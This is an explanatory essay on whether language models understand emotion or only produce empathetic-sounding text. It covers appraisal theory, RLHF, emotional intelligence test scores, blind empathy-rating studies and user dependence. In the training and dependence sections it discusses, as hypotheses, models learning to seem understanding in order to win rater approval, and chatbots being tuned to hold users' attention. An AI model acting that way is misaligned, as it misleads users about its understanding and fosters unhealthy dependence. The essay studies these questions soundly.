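# Emotional understanding and empathetic-sounding text in language models: how the two are told apart, and whether warm chatbots make users dependent

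## What would it mean for a language model to understand emotion?

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots on these models. People use the chatbots for work, but they also talk to them about breakups and family arguments, and surveys have begun to measure how many people use them for emotional support. The replies tend to be kind, and human raters often judge them more empathetic than replies that people wrote, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

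Researchers disagree about what such a rating shows. A caring reply may come from a correct understanding of what the person feels and wants, or only from training on the large amount of caring language on the internet. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the reply, and it also bears on whether warm chatbots make some users dependent on them.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My sister's doing a lunch for Mum's birthday on Saturday. I found out when my cousin asked what I was bringing. It's fine, I'm probably working anyway. Should I still send flowers?" One possible reply is: "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard. Your feelings are completely valid, and it's okay to take time for yourself. I'm here whenever you want to talk." Another is: "Yes, send them. They're for your mum, and nothing you've said suggests that she left you out. Hearing it from your cousin is a rotten way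 to find out, though. Did your sister leave you off the list, do you think, or just assume you'd be working?"

The first reply would work just as well for a divorce or a failed exam, and it doesn't address the question about flowers. The second would make no sense to anyone else. To write it, one has to infer that the writer doesn't mean "it's fine", that the writer is hurt about the invitation rather than the meal, that the sister is more likely to be at fault than the mother, and that the sister may not be at fault at all.

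Expressed empathy, perceived empathy and emotional understanding are easy to confuse. Expressed empathy is the caring, validating language in a reply, whatever produced it, and the first reply has more of it. Perceived empathy is how understood or cared for a reader or user reports feeling. Either reply could rate higher on this, since plenty of people would prefer the first, and someone who wanted only comfort might be right to. Emotional understanding is the ability to work out what a person feels, why, and what response they want. It shows in correct predictions and fitting behaviour. The second reply gives some reason to suspect it, mainly because of its attunement, the fit between a reply and the details of this person's situation. But one good reply could be luck, and a model that understood the message perfectly well might still produce the bland first reply because its training favoured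 blandness.

### Empathy and its kinds

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* illustrates cognitive empathy with the example of someone who sees a stranger cry and can infer that the stranger is sad without feeling sad or even caring. The two kinds draw on partly distinct brain networks, according to *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, and injury or treatment can affect one more than the other.

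Van Duijn and colleagues cite a stricter definition by the researchers Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer, on which empathy requires a feeling that matches the other person's, arises from observing their state, and comes with an awareness of where it came from. That awareness separates empathy from emotional contagion. For example, a mouse may catch the stress of a companion with a trapped foot without registering why the companion is stressed. By this definition, a system that feels nothing cannot empathise, however kind its sentences, though it could still have cognitive empathy in the looser sense.

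Studies of machines often use "affective empathy" and "cognitive empathy" differently from psychologists. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, use "affective empathy" for generating a response that suits the other person's state, which requires no feeling. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) defines affective empathy as the ability to understand emotions and includes responding appropriately in cognitive empathy, which is close to the reverse of the psychologists' usage. So a finding that a model "shows affective empathy" may mean only that its replies were suitable.

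### What there is to understand

Emotional intelligence in people involves more than naming emotions. A standard account, the four-branch model, divides it into perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotion. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest form of the model and a revised test. Perceiving covers reading a feeling from a face or posture. Using, now called "connecting emotions", includes, for example, relating a feeling to bodily sensations or picking a task that a person in a given mood will do well. Understanding includes knowing how a feeling is likely to change after an event and which simpler feelings combine into a complex one. Managing means choosing a response that will bring about a particular emotional result in oneself or someone else.

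The branch called "understanding" is narrower than emotional understanding as defined above, which also includes perceiving and part of managing. With the birthday message, a model has to notice that "it's fine" hides something (perceiving), predict what an apology from the sister would change (understanding), and judge whether to console or answer the question about flowers (managing).

Unlike a list of abilities, appraisal theory offers an explanation of why the same lunch would leave one person hurt and another relieved. Its central idea, as Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues describe it in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, is that emotions follow from how a person judges an event against their needs, attachments, values and goals. In most versions of the theory, the person judges whether the event matters to them, whether it helps or obstructs what they want, how certain they are, who or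 what caused it, and whether they can do anything about it. Richard Lazarus, for example, linked fear to an event that a person judges to be relevant, obstructive and hard to cope with. The theory ties emotions consistently to judgements but not to events, because people judge the same event differently.

Which unpleasant emotion people feel depends largely on who or what they hold responsible. In *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany*, Bender, Spada and colleagues (2012) propose that people tend to feel anger when someone else is responsible for a bad event, guilt or shame when they are responsible themselves, and sadness when circumstances are. They gave people in both countries short written scenarios and asked about cause, responsibility and feeling. Blaming others went with higher ratings of anger, while blaming oneself or circumstances went with more shame, guilt and sadness. The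 two cultures differed in whom they tended to hold responsible, and their emotions differed accordingly.

In the lunch example, anger is likely if the sister deliberately kept the writer off the list. If the writer ruined last year's party and thinks they deserved to be excluded, shame is likelier. If the invitation went to an old phone number, the writer probably feels only disappointment. The lunch is the same in all three cases, which is why the second reply ends by asking what the sister did. *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* notes that one can also work in the other direction, using a person's reaction to predict how they interpreted the situation. A system that had only learned to put sad words near "birthday" and "left out" would have trouble with both inferences. Theorists do not fully agree on the list of judgements, though, and because of the cultural differences, a bare description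 of an event often has no single right emotion.

A model doesn't have to feel emotions to understand them in the functional sense used here, and whether it feels anything is left open. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains internal patterns for emotion concepts and that these patterns influence its output. They call the result "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even the functional label, arguing that the patterns change the output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotion causes in animals. That dispute doesn't need to be settled here. A novelist can track a character's dread through a whole book without feeling any, and emotional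 understanding depends on that kind of tracking.

### How training could produce either one

Developers make a chatbot in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train a model on a vast collection of mostly human writing. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Anything that improves the model's predictions lowers its total penalty over trillions of words.

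A language model can predict text better if it tracks people's feelings. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the Claude research, points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and that a character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Suppose a story reads "She said it was fine and". A model that represents her as hurt will give more weight to her putting the phone face down than a model that represents her as fine. This is a reason to think that pretraining could produce emotional understanding, but it doesn't show that it does, because the training text also contains many condolence cards and supportive forum posts, and learning their stock phrases improves prediction too.

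Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to write as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two replies to a message, and a rater picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies so that the scores predict the raters' picks. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores. The developers then adjust the first model to write replies that score higher.

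The rater who gives those scores is usually not the person with the sister. The rater reads each reply once, perhaps in a hurry, and never learns how Saturday went. Under those conditions, warm wording is a safe way to get a reply chosen. A specific guess about an unstated feeling might do better if it seems right, but it can also be wrong, and the rater has no way to check it. Rewarding replies that please at first sight could well teach a model to appear to understand, whether or not it does.

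It is less clear how far this happens. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that RLHF may favour "stochastic empathy", a statistical mimicry of emotional phrasing, over reasoning about feelings. Their results might fit this hypothesis, but they didn't test it, because they compared nine finished models without varying how any of them was trained. Bollepally and colleagues cite earlier work that also fits it, in which RLHF-trained models leaned towards positive emotional content and handled negative emotions less well. But raters can surely recognise a perceptive reply, so RLHF may reward understanding too. Anthropic also argues that the assistant character draws on knowledge of human behaviour from pretraining in situations its developers' instructions don't cover. The two training stages therefore don't divide neatly into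 one that builds understanding and one that fakes it, and a single model may have learned both and use either depending on the message.

### Evidence that would separate the two

The simplest evidence that a model understands emotion is that it can correctly predict, from what a person has said, what they feel and what they want from the reply. Ideally, that person supplies the correct answer. Tests of emotional intelligence mostly cannot work this way. Mayer and colleagues describe "target scoring", in which test-takers guess the reactions of a particular individual, as a discarded approach, partly because some individuals react idiosyncratically. That is a sensible reason for a general test of ability, but in a conversation the model has to understand one particular person, who may be idiosyncratic. It could know what most people would feel and still misread that person. Another problem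 with old test questions is that they may be in the model's training data along with their answers.

A reply can show attunement to detail. Lv and colleagues report a scenario in which a woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The model Doubao identified that contrast as the source of the hurt. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. A rough check for attunement is to ask how many other messages the reply would suit, but a model can pass it by repeating a person's details without understanding which one hurts.

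A third sign of understanding is that the system changes its approach when warmth fails. Suppose the writer answers the bland reply with "I didn't ask for sympathy, I asked about flowers." A system that has worked out what the writer wants should drop the sympathy and answer the question, while one that has learned only to sound caring will probably apologise warmly and offer more of the same. Testing for this requires conversations of several turns in which the first approach goes wrong.

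Experimenters can also hold the wording nearly fixed and change the meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the internal pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" weakened. Because only the number changed, a reaction to emotional vocabulary cannot explain the result. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process speech, putting the same utterance into different contexts, or the same words into different tones of voice. The Tylenol result indicates that the model registered danger, but the user might be relaxed, and a model that understood them would have to represent their calm as well as the threat to their liver.

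That experiment looks inside the model, which is the remaining kind of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues separate three levels: what a model does, what information its internal activations carry, and whether the model uses that information. For the second level, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property such as "this person is angry" from the activations. A powerful enough probe may learn to work out the answer by itself, and the information it finds may not affect what the model writes. Researchers therefore also intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. The strongest case for understanding would combine behaviour that holds up when the test changes, internal representations of the relevant feelings, and a demonstrated effect of those representations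 on the reply.

### Whether competent behaviour is enough

Some philosophers would find that last demand unnecessary. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means attributing beliefs and desires to any system whose behaviour one can predict well by doing so. For example, one can say that a thermostat turns on the heating when it "finds" the room too cold, and the description works without the thermostat having any inner life. On a strong reading, words like "believes" and "understands" only ever mean that such a description predicts behaviour well. On that reading, a model understands grief if treating it as though it does lets one predict, across enough cases, how it will respond to grieving people, and there is no further fact to look for.

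The classic argument against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce fluent Chinese answers without understanding them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated it for language models. They imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the two people using it. The octopus can make small talk, but it fails when the other person needs help fending off a bear, because it has never had access to the world that the words refer to. Applied to emotion, the objection would be that a model can't understand bereavement because it has only read about losing someone.

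Van Duijn and colleagues collect several decent replies. One, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text can teach those relations. This argument seems stronger for emotion than for many other subjects.

That reply is stronger for emotion than for many other subjects. If the appraisal theorists are right, resentment differs from guilt largely in who did what to whom and what the action obstructed, and stories are full of such details. Text probably conveys less of the bodily side of emotion. Ellie Pavlick argues that the question is empirical, and that researchers should examine the models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments.

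Anyone who defines emotional understanding functionally accepts much of Dennett's view. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much behaviour is enough, and of what sort. One warm reply is a tiny sample and easy to produce. Evidence from inside a model is useful because testers can try only so many situations, and knowing how a model arrives at its replies helps to predict what it will do in the next one. Even someone who thinks understanding is just competent behaviour can want that evidence.

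### Dependence, attachment and heavy use

Emotional dependence means wanting or needing contact with a chatbot so much that separation causes distress or the contact crowds out other things, such as sleep, work or other people. Attachment is a feeling of closeness to the chatbot and some wish for that bond to continue. People form bonds with many things without coming to harm. Heavy use refers only to the amount of time spent or the number of messages sent.

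Heavy use, attachment and dependence can occur separately. A student who practises Spanish with a chatbot for two hours a day is a heavy user, but may not care if a different chatbot replaces it. A widower who enjoys a nightly chat and would miss it is attached, but he is not dependent if he still sees his friends and sleeps well when the service is down. Someone who spends only twenty minutes a day with a chatbot, but panics during an outage and has stopped ringing her sister, is dependent. A study that measures only minutes of use can miss her, because she is the lightest user of the three.

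Users can become dependent on a chatbot that doesn't understand them, because the bond forms on their side and perceived empathy may be enough to create it. Anthropic warns that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust or over-attachment. It is hard to predict what real understanding would add. A model that read the birthday message correctly might encourage its writer to call the sister. But if the developer wanted longer conversations, the same skill could make the chatbot easier to talk to than the sister is.

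## Do high scores on emotional intelligence tests show understanding?

The quickest way to assess a model's emotional understanding is to give it a test that psychologists wrote for people. Models score very well on these tests, usually better than the people who took them. Whether high scores show understanding depends on what the tests measure and whether they measure the same thing in models.

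### How an ability test works

An ability test describes a situation in a few sentences and offers a choice of answers. Some items ask what the person in the story feels, and others ask what someone should do about it. The test has right and wrong answers, unlike a questionnaire about one's own empathy, so its makers need an answer key. They can derive the key from a theory of emotion, ask a panel of experts, or accept the answer that most people give.

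An item of this type might read: "Marek is flying home for his daughter's school play. Fog closes the airport and he misses it. Marek is most likely to feel (a) guilt, (b) anger, (c) sadness, (d) contempt, (e) relief." Under appraisal theory, the correct answer is (c), because Marek wanted to be there and nobody is responsible for the fog. If he had picked the later flight to save forty pounds, the correct answer would be guilt. Only the correct answer earns a point, and the final score is the share of items the test-taker got right.

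Many real fathers would also feel guilty about the fog, and their answers would count as wrong. This happens to models too. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which Dalal and colleagues gave models a test of this kind and asked people to look at some of the answers marked wrong. Some turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation.

### Models against people

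In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests.

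| Test | What the test-taker does | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), 42 items | Picks the emotion a character most likely feels, or its likely cause | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends, 20 items | Picks the two emotions that a longer story conveys | Theory and research on emotional cues | 85% | 67% |
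| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), 44 items | Picks the most effective action for a character in a bad situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation, 28 items | Picks the two thoughts they would have in an upsetting moment at work | Research on helpful and unhelpful coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management, 20 items | Picks what they would do when a colleague or client is upset | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

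The models' true lead is probably smaller than 25 points. The human averages come from older studies, mostly of students, and other groups have done better. People whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited online averaged 69% on a short form of the STEM, compared with 52% in the original sample. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compares models with psychology students at the University of Sydney, who averaged 71% on the STEU. GPT-4o scored 80%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only two points ahead of the students and Gemini 1.5 Pro was level with them.

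The two largest gaps between models and people, of 30 points each, may reflect people's honesty about their habits rather than a lack of knowledge. The Geneva workplace tests ask people what they *would* think or do, which isn't always what they believe is best. In one regulation item, you have just finished an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. The options include accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and deciding that yours is always unfair to you. Someone who tends to brood may know that the first thought is healthier but still choose the second, because it's the one they would have. The test gives half marks for one good thought out of two, so random choices would earn 50% on average. People averaged 56%. It seems more likely that many of them answered honestly than that adults know so little about which thoughts help. The models had no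 workplace habits to report, so they could choose the healthy thoughts.

Schlegel and colleagues discuss the difference between people's best performance and their usual one. They treat it as a practical advantage for the models, which don't get tired or moody. That may be right, but the difference also makes these two comparisons poor evidence of whether people or models understand more.

### A model as the test-writer

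In the second part of the study, the researchers told ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had missed, then asked it to write new items of the same kinds, with answer keys. To check that it wasn't just rewording the originals, they had 434 people rate how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones. The raters judged 13 of the 105 new scenarios to be close to an old one, and most of those shared a setting or topic rather than specific details.

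The researchers then tried the new items on 467 people in five studies. Each participant took one original test and ChatGPT's version of it, along with a vocabulary test and a second test of emotional intelligence. Nobody told them that a model had written some of the questions.

Overall, the two sets were equally difficult, with people getting 62% right on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT's versions, but some individual tests differed widely. On the STEM, people got 93% of ChatGPT's items right and 69% of the originals, so the new version was far too easy. On the blends test, they got only 47% of ChatGPT's items right, against 68% of the originals. ChatGPT's version of the STEU had an internal consistency of just 0.11, on a measure that is near 1 when all the items measure the same thing, although the original managed only 0.41. Participants also found ChatGPT's scenarios slightly less varied.

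Still, people who did well on an original test tended to do well on ChatGPT's version (the correlation was 0.46). This is better evidence of understanding than a high score, because to write a good item, a model has to invent a situation, decide what a person in it would feel, and come up with plausible wrong answers. The correlation suggests that ChatGPT-4's answer keys mostly agreed with the original keys about what people feel. But ChatGPT was given the original items as templates, and it wrote its own keys, so when few people choose the "correct" answer to one of its blend items, the item may be hard or ChatGPT may be wrong about the emotion.

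In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post about the study, the researchers treat the models' ability to both solve and write the tests as a sign of deep conceptual understanding. Their paper concludes only that the models' responses are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions, a claim the data support better.

### Tests made for machines

Computer scientists have also built emotional intelligence tests for models. Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench, in which a model reads a dialogue and rates how intensely a character feels each of several emotions. The score depends on how closely the ratings match a reference set. This requires more than a multiple-choice item does, because the model has to judge whether a character is mildly sad or crushed. The original version had 60 questions. Paech set the reference ratings and collected no human scores, so researchers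 could use the benchmark to rank models but not to compare them with people. The EQ-Bench website now lists that version as a legacy test, and its successor uses role-plays that another model judges.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *EmoBench* to keep models from answering by matching familiar patterns, such as "losing something" with "sad". They first asked GPT-4 for example scenarios, but these named the emotions outright and took little thought to solve, so the researchers wrote 400 questions by hand, each available in English and Chinese. Half test understanding, and a model has to identify both the emotion and its cause. The other half ask for the most effective action or reply in a dilemma. In English, GPT-4 got 60% of the understanding questions right and about 76% of the dilemmas. The 48 human participants did better on average, though GPT-4 came close on the dilemmas.

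The mistakes are more informative than the total scores. In one item, Susan has received a job offer after countless rejections and is crying when her mother walks in and runs to hug her. Models tended to answer that the mother feels delight, but she has seen only the tears, so the right answer is nervousness. In another, a teacher gives F as his highest mark, and models treated a student's F as a disappointment. One would expect these errors from a system that links job offers with joy and F with failure without keeping track of who knows what. GPT-4 is several generations old, though, so the lead humans had on EmoBench doesn't describe current models.

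Newer systems have taken harder tests that use video and sound. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 13 tasks, from naming the emotion in a song to explaining why people laughed. In a 2026 update, Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 70.5 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 66.5 (random guessing earns about 25). Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached 62.3. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best on sarcasm (86%) and humour (83%), but it scored only 72% on recognising emotion in speech and sometimes confused fear with sadness. Every model scored below 20% on a task that asks for both a speaker's emotion and their intention, which might be due to the task's labels as much as to the models.

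Hu and colleagues say these results are well below human level, but their selection of clips probably favours people. Three reviewers watched each clip, and the researchers kept it only if the majority's answer matched the original label. That makes the labels more reliable but also removes clips that people find confusing.

### Asking a model how empathetic it is

Williams and Rosman put 11 models through four tests between June and November 2024, and concluded that large models have high cognitive but low affective empathy. Their evidence for high cognitive empathy comes from the STEU, short stories about things like white lies and double bluffs, and pictures of people's eyes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got perfect scores on the stories, but the children they outscored were all twelve or younger. Results on the pictures were erratic. GPT-4o recognised every sad and surprised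 pair of eyes, while Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised only 6% of the happy ones.

The claim about affective empathy rests on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate how often they have various feelings and reactions towards others. Undergraduates scored about 44. The researchers prompted the models to answer as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences, and the models scored between 0 and 14, with GPT-4o highest.

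It is unclear what the models could have been reporting. A person filling in the questionnaire can recall the last time a friend cried. A model may answer "never" because its developer trained it to deny having feelings, and a different developer could train it to answer "always" without changing how well it recognizes people's emotions. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* objects that such first-person items assume the respondent has experiences and a stable self, and Sabour and colleagues consider self-report altogether unsuitable for language models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) raises similar doubts about models' psychological profiles in general.

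Five of the models scored exactly 0, which is strange given how the questionnaire is normally scored. It has 16 items worth up to four points each. Half of them describe a lack of concern and are reverse-scored, so answering "never" to every item gives a score of 32. To score 0 this way, a model would have to profess indifference on every item. The zeros could instead come from refusals to answer, or from adding up the responses without reversing any.

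Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a weak measure of affective empathy even in people. The low score mainly shows how the model describes itself, and is not evidence of whether it understands emotions.

### From the score to understanding

A model could pass some of these tests from memory, since anyone can download the full item lists of the STEU, the STEM and the blends test. Schlegel and colleagues' results give some evidence against recall. Copyright protects the Geneva regulation test's items, yet the models scored 86% on it, slightly more than on any of the public tests. The models also tended to do worse on the items that people find hard (the correlation was again 0.46), whereas recall should work equally well on easy and hard items.

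Near copies are harder to rule out. The internet is full of stories about parents who miss school plays, and a model might answer the question about Marek correctly just because it resembles them. If the difficult items are also the unusual ones, resemblance would explain the correlation too. Hu and colleagues report a possible case of a model relying on resemblance. AffectGPT, which was trained specifically on emotion tasks, did relatively well on the parts of EmoBench-M that resemble its training data, but averaged only 43.9 overall, behind most of the general-purpose models.

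The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. One can guess that "my boss is always unfair to me" is the unhealthy thought without reading about the boss. When Sabour and colleagues had models reason step by step, the models mostly checked whether each option was valid instead of following the character's feelings through the story. They also preferred answers that sound mature in general. In one dilemma, Peter's best friend jokes that he is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models had Peter apologise and promise to improve, although a joke in return would have been better. That habit would earn many points on a test whose best answers are usually constructive and polite. Testers could measure how many by showing models the options without the stories. Any score well above chance would then have nothing to do with understanding the character.

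New items and harder formats solve much of this problem. EmoBench's questions were new when GPT-4 was first tested on them, although they are now public and later models may have been trained on them. A model can't reach an intensity rating by eliminating the other options. Items like the one about the F deliberately change a single fact so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A model that gets many new items of that sort right has probably worked out how the situation looks to the person in it, which is part of emotional understanding but not all of it.

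Language models' scores on emotional tests also closely follow their general ability. Paech found that EQ-Bench scores correlate at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, such as law and chemistry. MMLU scores therefore account for about 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores. Among the people in Schlegel and colleagues' studies, the original emotional tests correlated only 0.24 with vocabulary. Psychologists want a test to have discriminant validity, which means that its scores don't correlate strongly with measures of other things. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) examines this property, among others, in models.

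The correlation between emotional test scores and general ability is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks. Almost any two tests will correlate strongly across a set of models that runs from tiny to enormous. Working out why Susan's mother is nervous also takes reasoning, so a good emotional test should partly depend on reasoning ability. Still, step-by-step thinking brought little or no improvement on EmoBench, and the "thinking" versions of models did not consistently beat the ordinary ones on EmoBench-M. The correlation does undermine the use of a high score as evidence of a separate emotional talent, because the score may only reflect the model's general ability.

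The most serious problem is that a model's test answers may not predict how it behaves. Tests are useful for people because they have predictive validity, meaning that scores predict relevant outcomes outside the test. Someone who can tell on paper that a colleague is ashamed will often notice it in the office too, because they use the same knowledge in both places. This may not hold for a model, because training may have shaped its test answers and its conversation quite differently. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked whether scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality matched models' behaviour. The correlations were only weakly positive or even negative, unlike in people, and reversing the order of the answer options changed the results. Those tests measure attitudes rather than ability, so emotional intelligence tests might predict behaviour better,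 but researchers would have to show that they do.

Testing conditions already seem to matter. Models normally take the STEU in a fresh conversation, but many chatbots now remember facts about their users. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reran the STEU with user profiles attached, along with a version of the STEM that turns each story into a user's own request for advice. The profiles changed the models' emotional reasoning, even though Marek's likely feeling doesn't depend on who is asking about him. Lv and colleagues found a wider gap across nine models, with those best at perceiving emotion often failing to stay empathetic when they had to hold a conversation.

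## Why do people rate chatbot replies as more empathetic than human ones?

Multiple-choice tests don't show how a model talks to someone who is upset, so researchers collect replies to the same message from models and people, then ask raters how empathetic each reply is. In a blind study, the raters don't know whether a model or a person wrote each reply. Models nearly always get higher ratings, even when the people have relevant training.

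### The blind rating studies

In the best-known early study, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took patients' questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers, put them to ChatGPT-3.5, and had health professionals rate both sets of answers. The professionals rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', according to *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026).

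Much of that gap is probably due to the circumstances. The doctors were answering in their free time and may have been trying to inform people rather than comfort them. ChatGPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Later studies gave the human writers a better chance by explicitly asking them to be empathetic.

*Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) compared replies to 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. The human replies came from a research assistant with psychology training, and the others came from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies with human replies to ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten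 online writers in the first experiment, and from five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line in the third. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 27 people who had psychology degrees. The study asked these people to answer Reddit posts as a close friend would, with as much empathy as they could.

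| Study | Human writers | Raters | Models' lead on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Doctors on a public forum | Health professionals | About 1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | One research assistant | 193 people online | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 1 | Five selected online writers | 54 people online | 0.6 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 3, blind group | Five crisis-line volunteers | 126 people online | 0.8 |
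| Gueorguieva and colleagues | 27 people with psychology degrees | 500 people online | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The crisis volunteers scored no higher than the selected online writers. But they normally help callers by telephone, so writing was not their usual medium. There were also only five of them. Having many raters helps establish that these five people's replies scored lower than GPT-4's, but it doesn't show much about crisis workers in general.

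Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *AI-Generated Empathy*. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite Ong and colleagues' pooled estimate, based on 19 effects that all favoured the models, that model replies score 0.54 standard deviations higher than human ones on average. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average model reply above about 70% of human replies.

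Howcroft and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.87, in healthcare studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Thirteen of the 15 studies they reviewed favoured a chatbot, and the other two, both in dermatology, favoured the doctors. But results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic, and the reviewers judged six of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Fourteen of the 15 used unvalidated measures of empathy. One asked raters "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", so a friendly reply could score well without being empathetic.

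### Length, patience and validation

One explanation is length, since a long reply looks like more effort. ChatGPT's answers in the Ayers study were longer than the doctors', but Lee and colleagues note that they were also rated higher than the doctors' longest answers. Lee and colleagues told their models not to exceed 150 words, but in a second study with 120 posts, GPT-4 averaged 186 and Llama 2 averaged 219. They suspect that training has taught the models to write the longer replies people prefer.

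But length can't explain the results of Gueorguieva and colleagues. Their human writers averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and more than Llama 3.1 (147) or Qwen2.5 (166), but all three models got higher ratings.

Another explanation is that chatbots don't get tired. In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Desmond Ong points out that a chatbot will answer at length at 2 a.m. and never loses patience. This is surely part of chatbots' appeal in daily life, and it may explain some of the gap in empathy ratings between them and busy doctors. It explains less in experiments where each person wrote ten or fifteen replies specifically for the study, though some of them may have got bored.

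Steady validation probably matters more. In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked 58 people to score replies from GPT-4 and the crisis volunteers on understanding, validation and caring. GPT-4 led on all three, by the most on caring (0.55 points) and the least on understanding (0.24). These scores statistically accounted for part of the difference in rated compassion. Across the experiments, GPT-4 was also further ahead when the message described something bad, which is when people most expect sympathy.

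The Association for Psychological Science also reports a more general explanation from Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth. When hundreds of people guess the weight of a cow, their errors largely cancel, and the average is closer than most of the individual guesses. A model that has learned from many attempts at comforting people may likewise produce something near their average, without the clumsy remarks that spoil many individual replies. If Thornton is right, models can outscore most people without understanding the person they're answering any better. They would probably also do worst with someone whose reaction is unusual, and a rater who has only read a stranger's post is unlikely to notice that.

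### The recurring formula

Replies from the same model resemble each other a good deal. Lee and colleagues found that each model they tested had distinctive wording. GPT-4 often used "completely understandable" and recommended professional help, Mistral apologised a lot ("really sorry"), and Llama 2 used "hey", "totally" and emojis. A simple classifier given only the frequent words and emojis could usually identify the model. When the researchers used those features to predict the empathy ratings, "sorry", "really sorry" and a broken-heart emoji all went with higher ratings.

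Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for a formula in the order of a reply's parts rather than in its wording. They defined ten "tactics", including validation, paraphrasing, advice, asking questions and self-disclosure, and human coders marked which phrases used which tactic. The researchers then wrote each reply as a sequence of letters standing for tactics and searched for patterns that matched as many sequences as possible.

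The pattern begins with an optional expression of emotion ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), followed by paraphrasing and validation in any order. Another expression of emotion or a word of encouragement may follow. The reply then alternates between stretches of advice, information and paraphrase and stretches of reassurance. The full pattern matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and covered most of the text in those replies. It matched 40% of the replies by people with psychology degrees.

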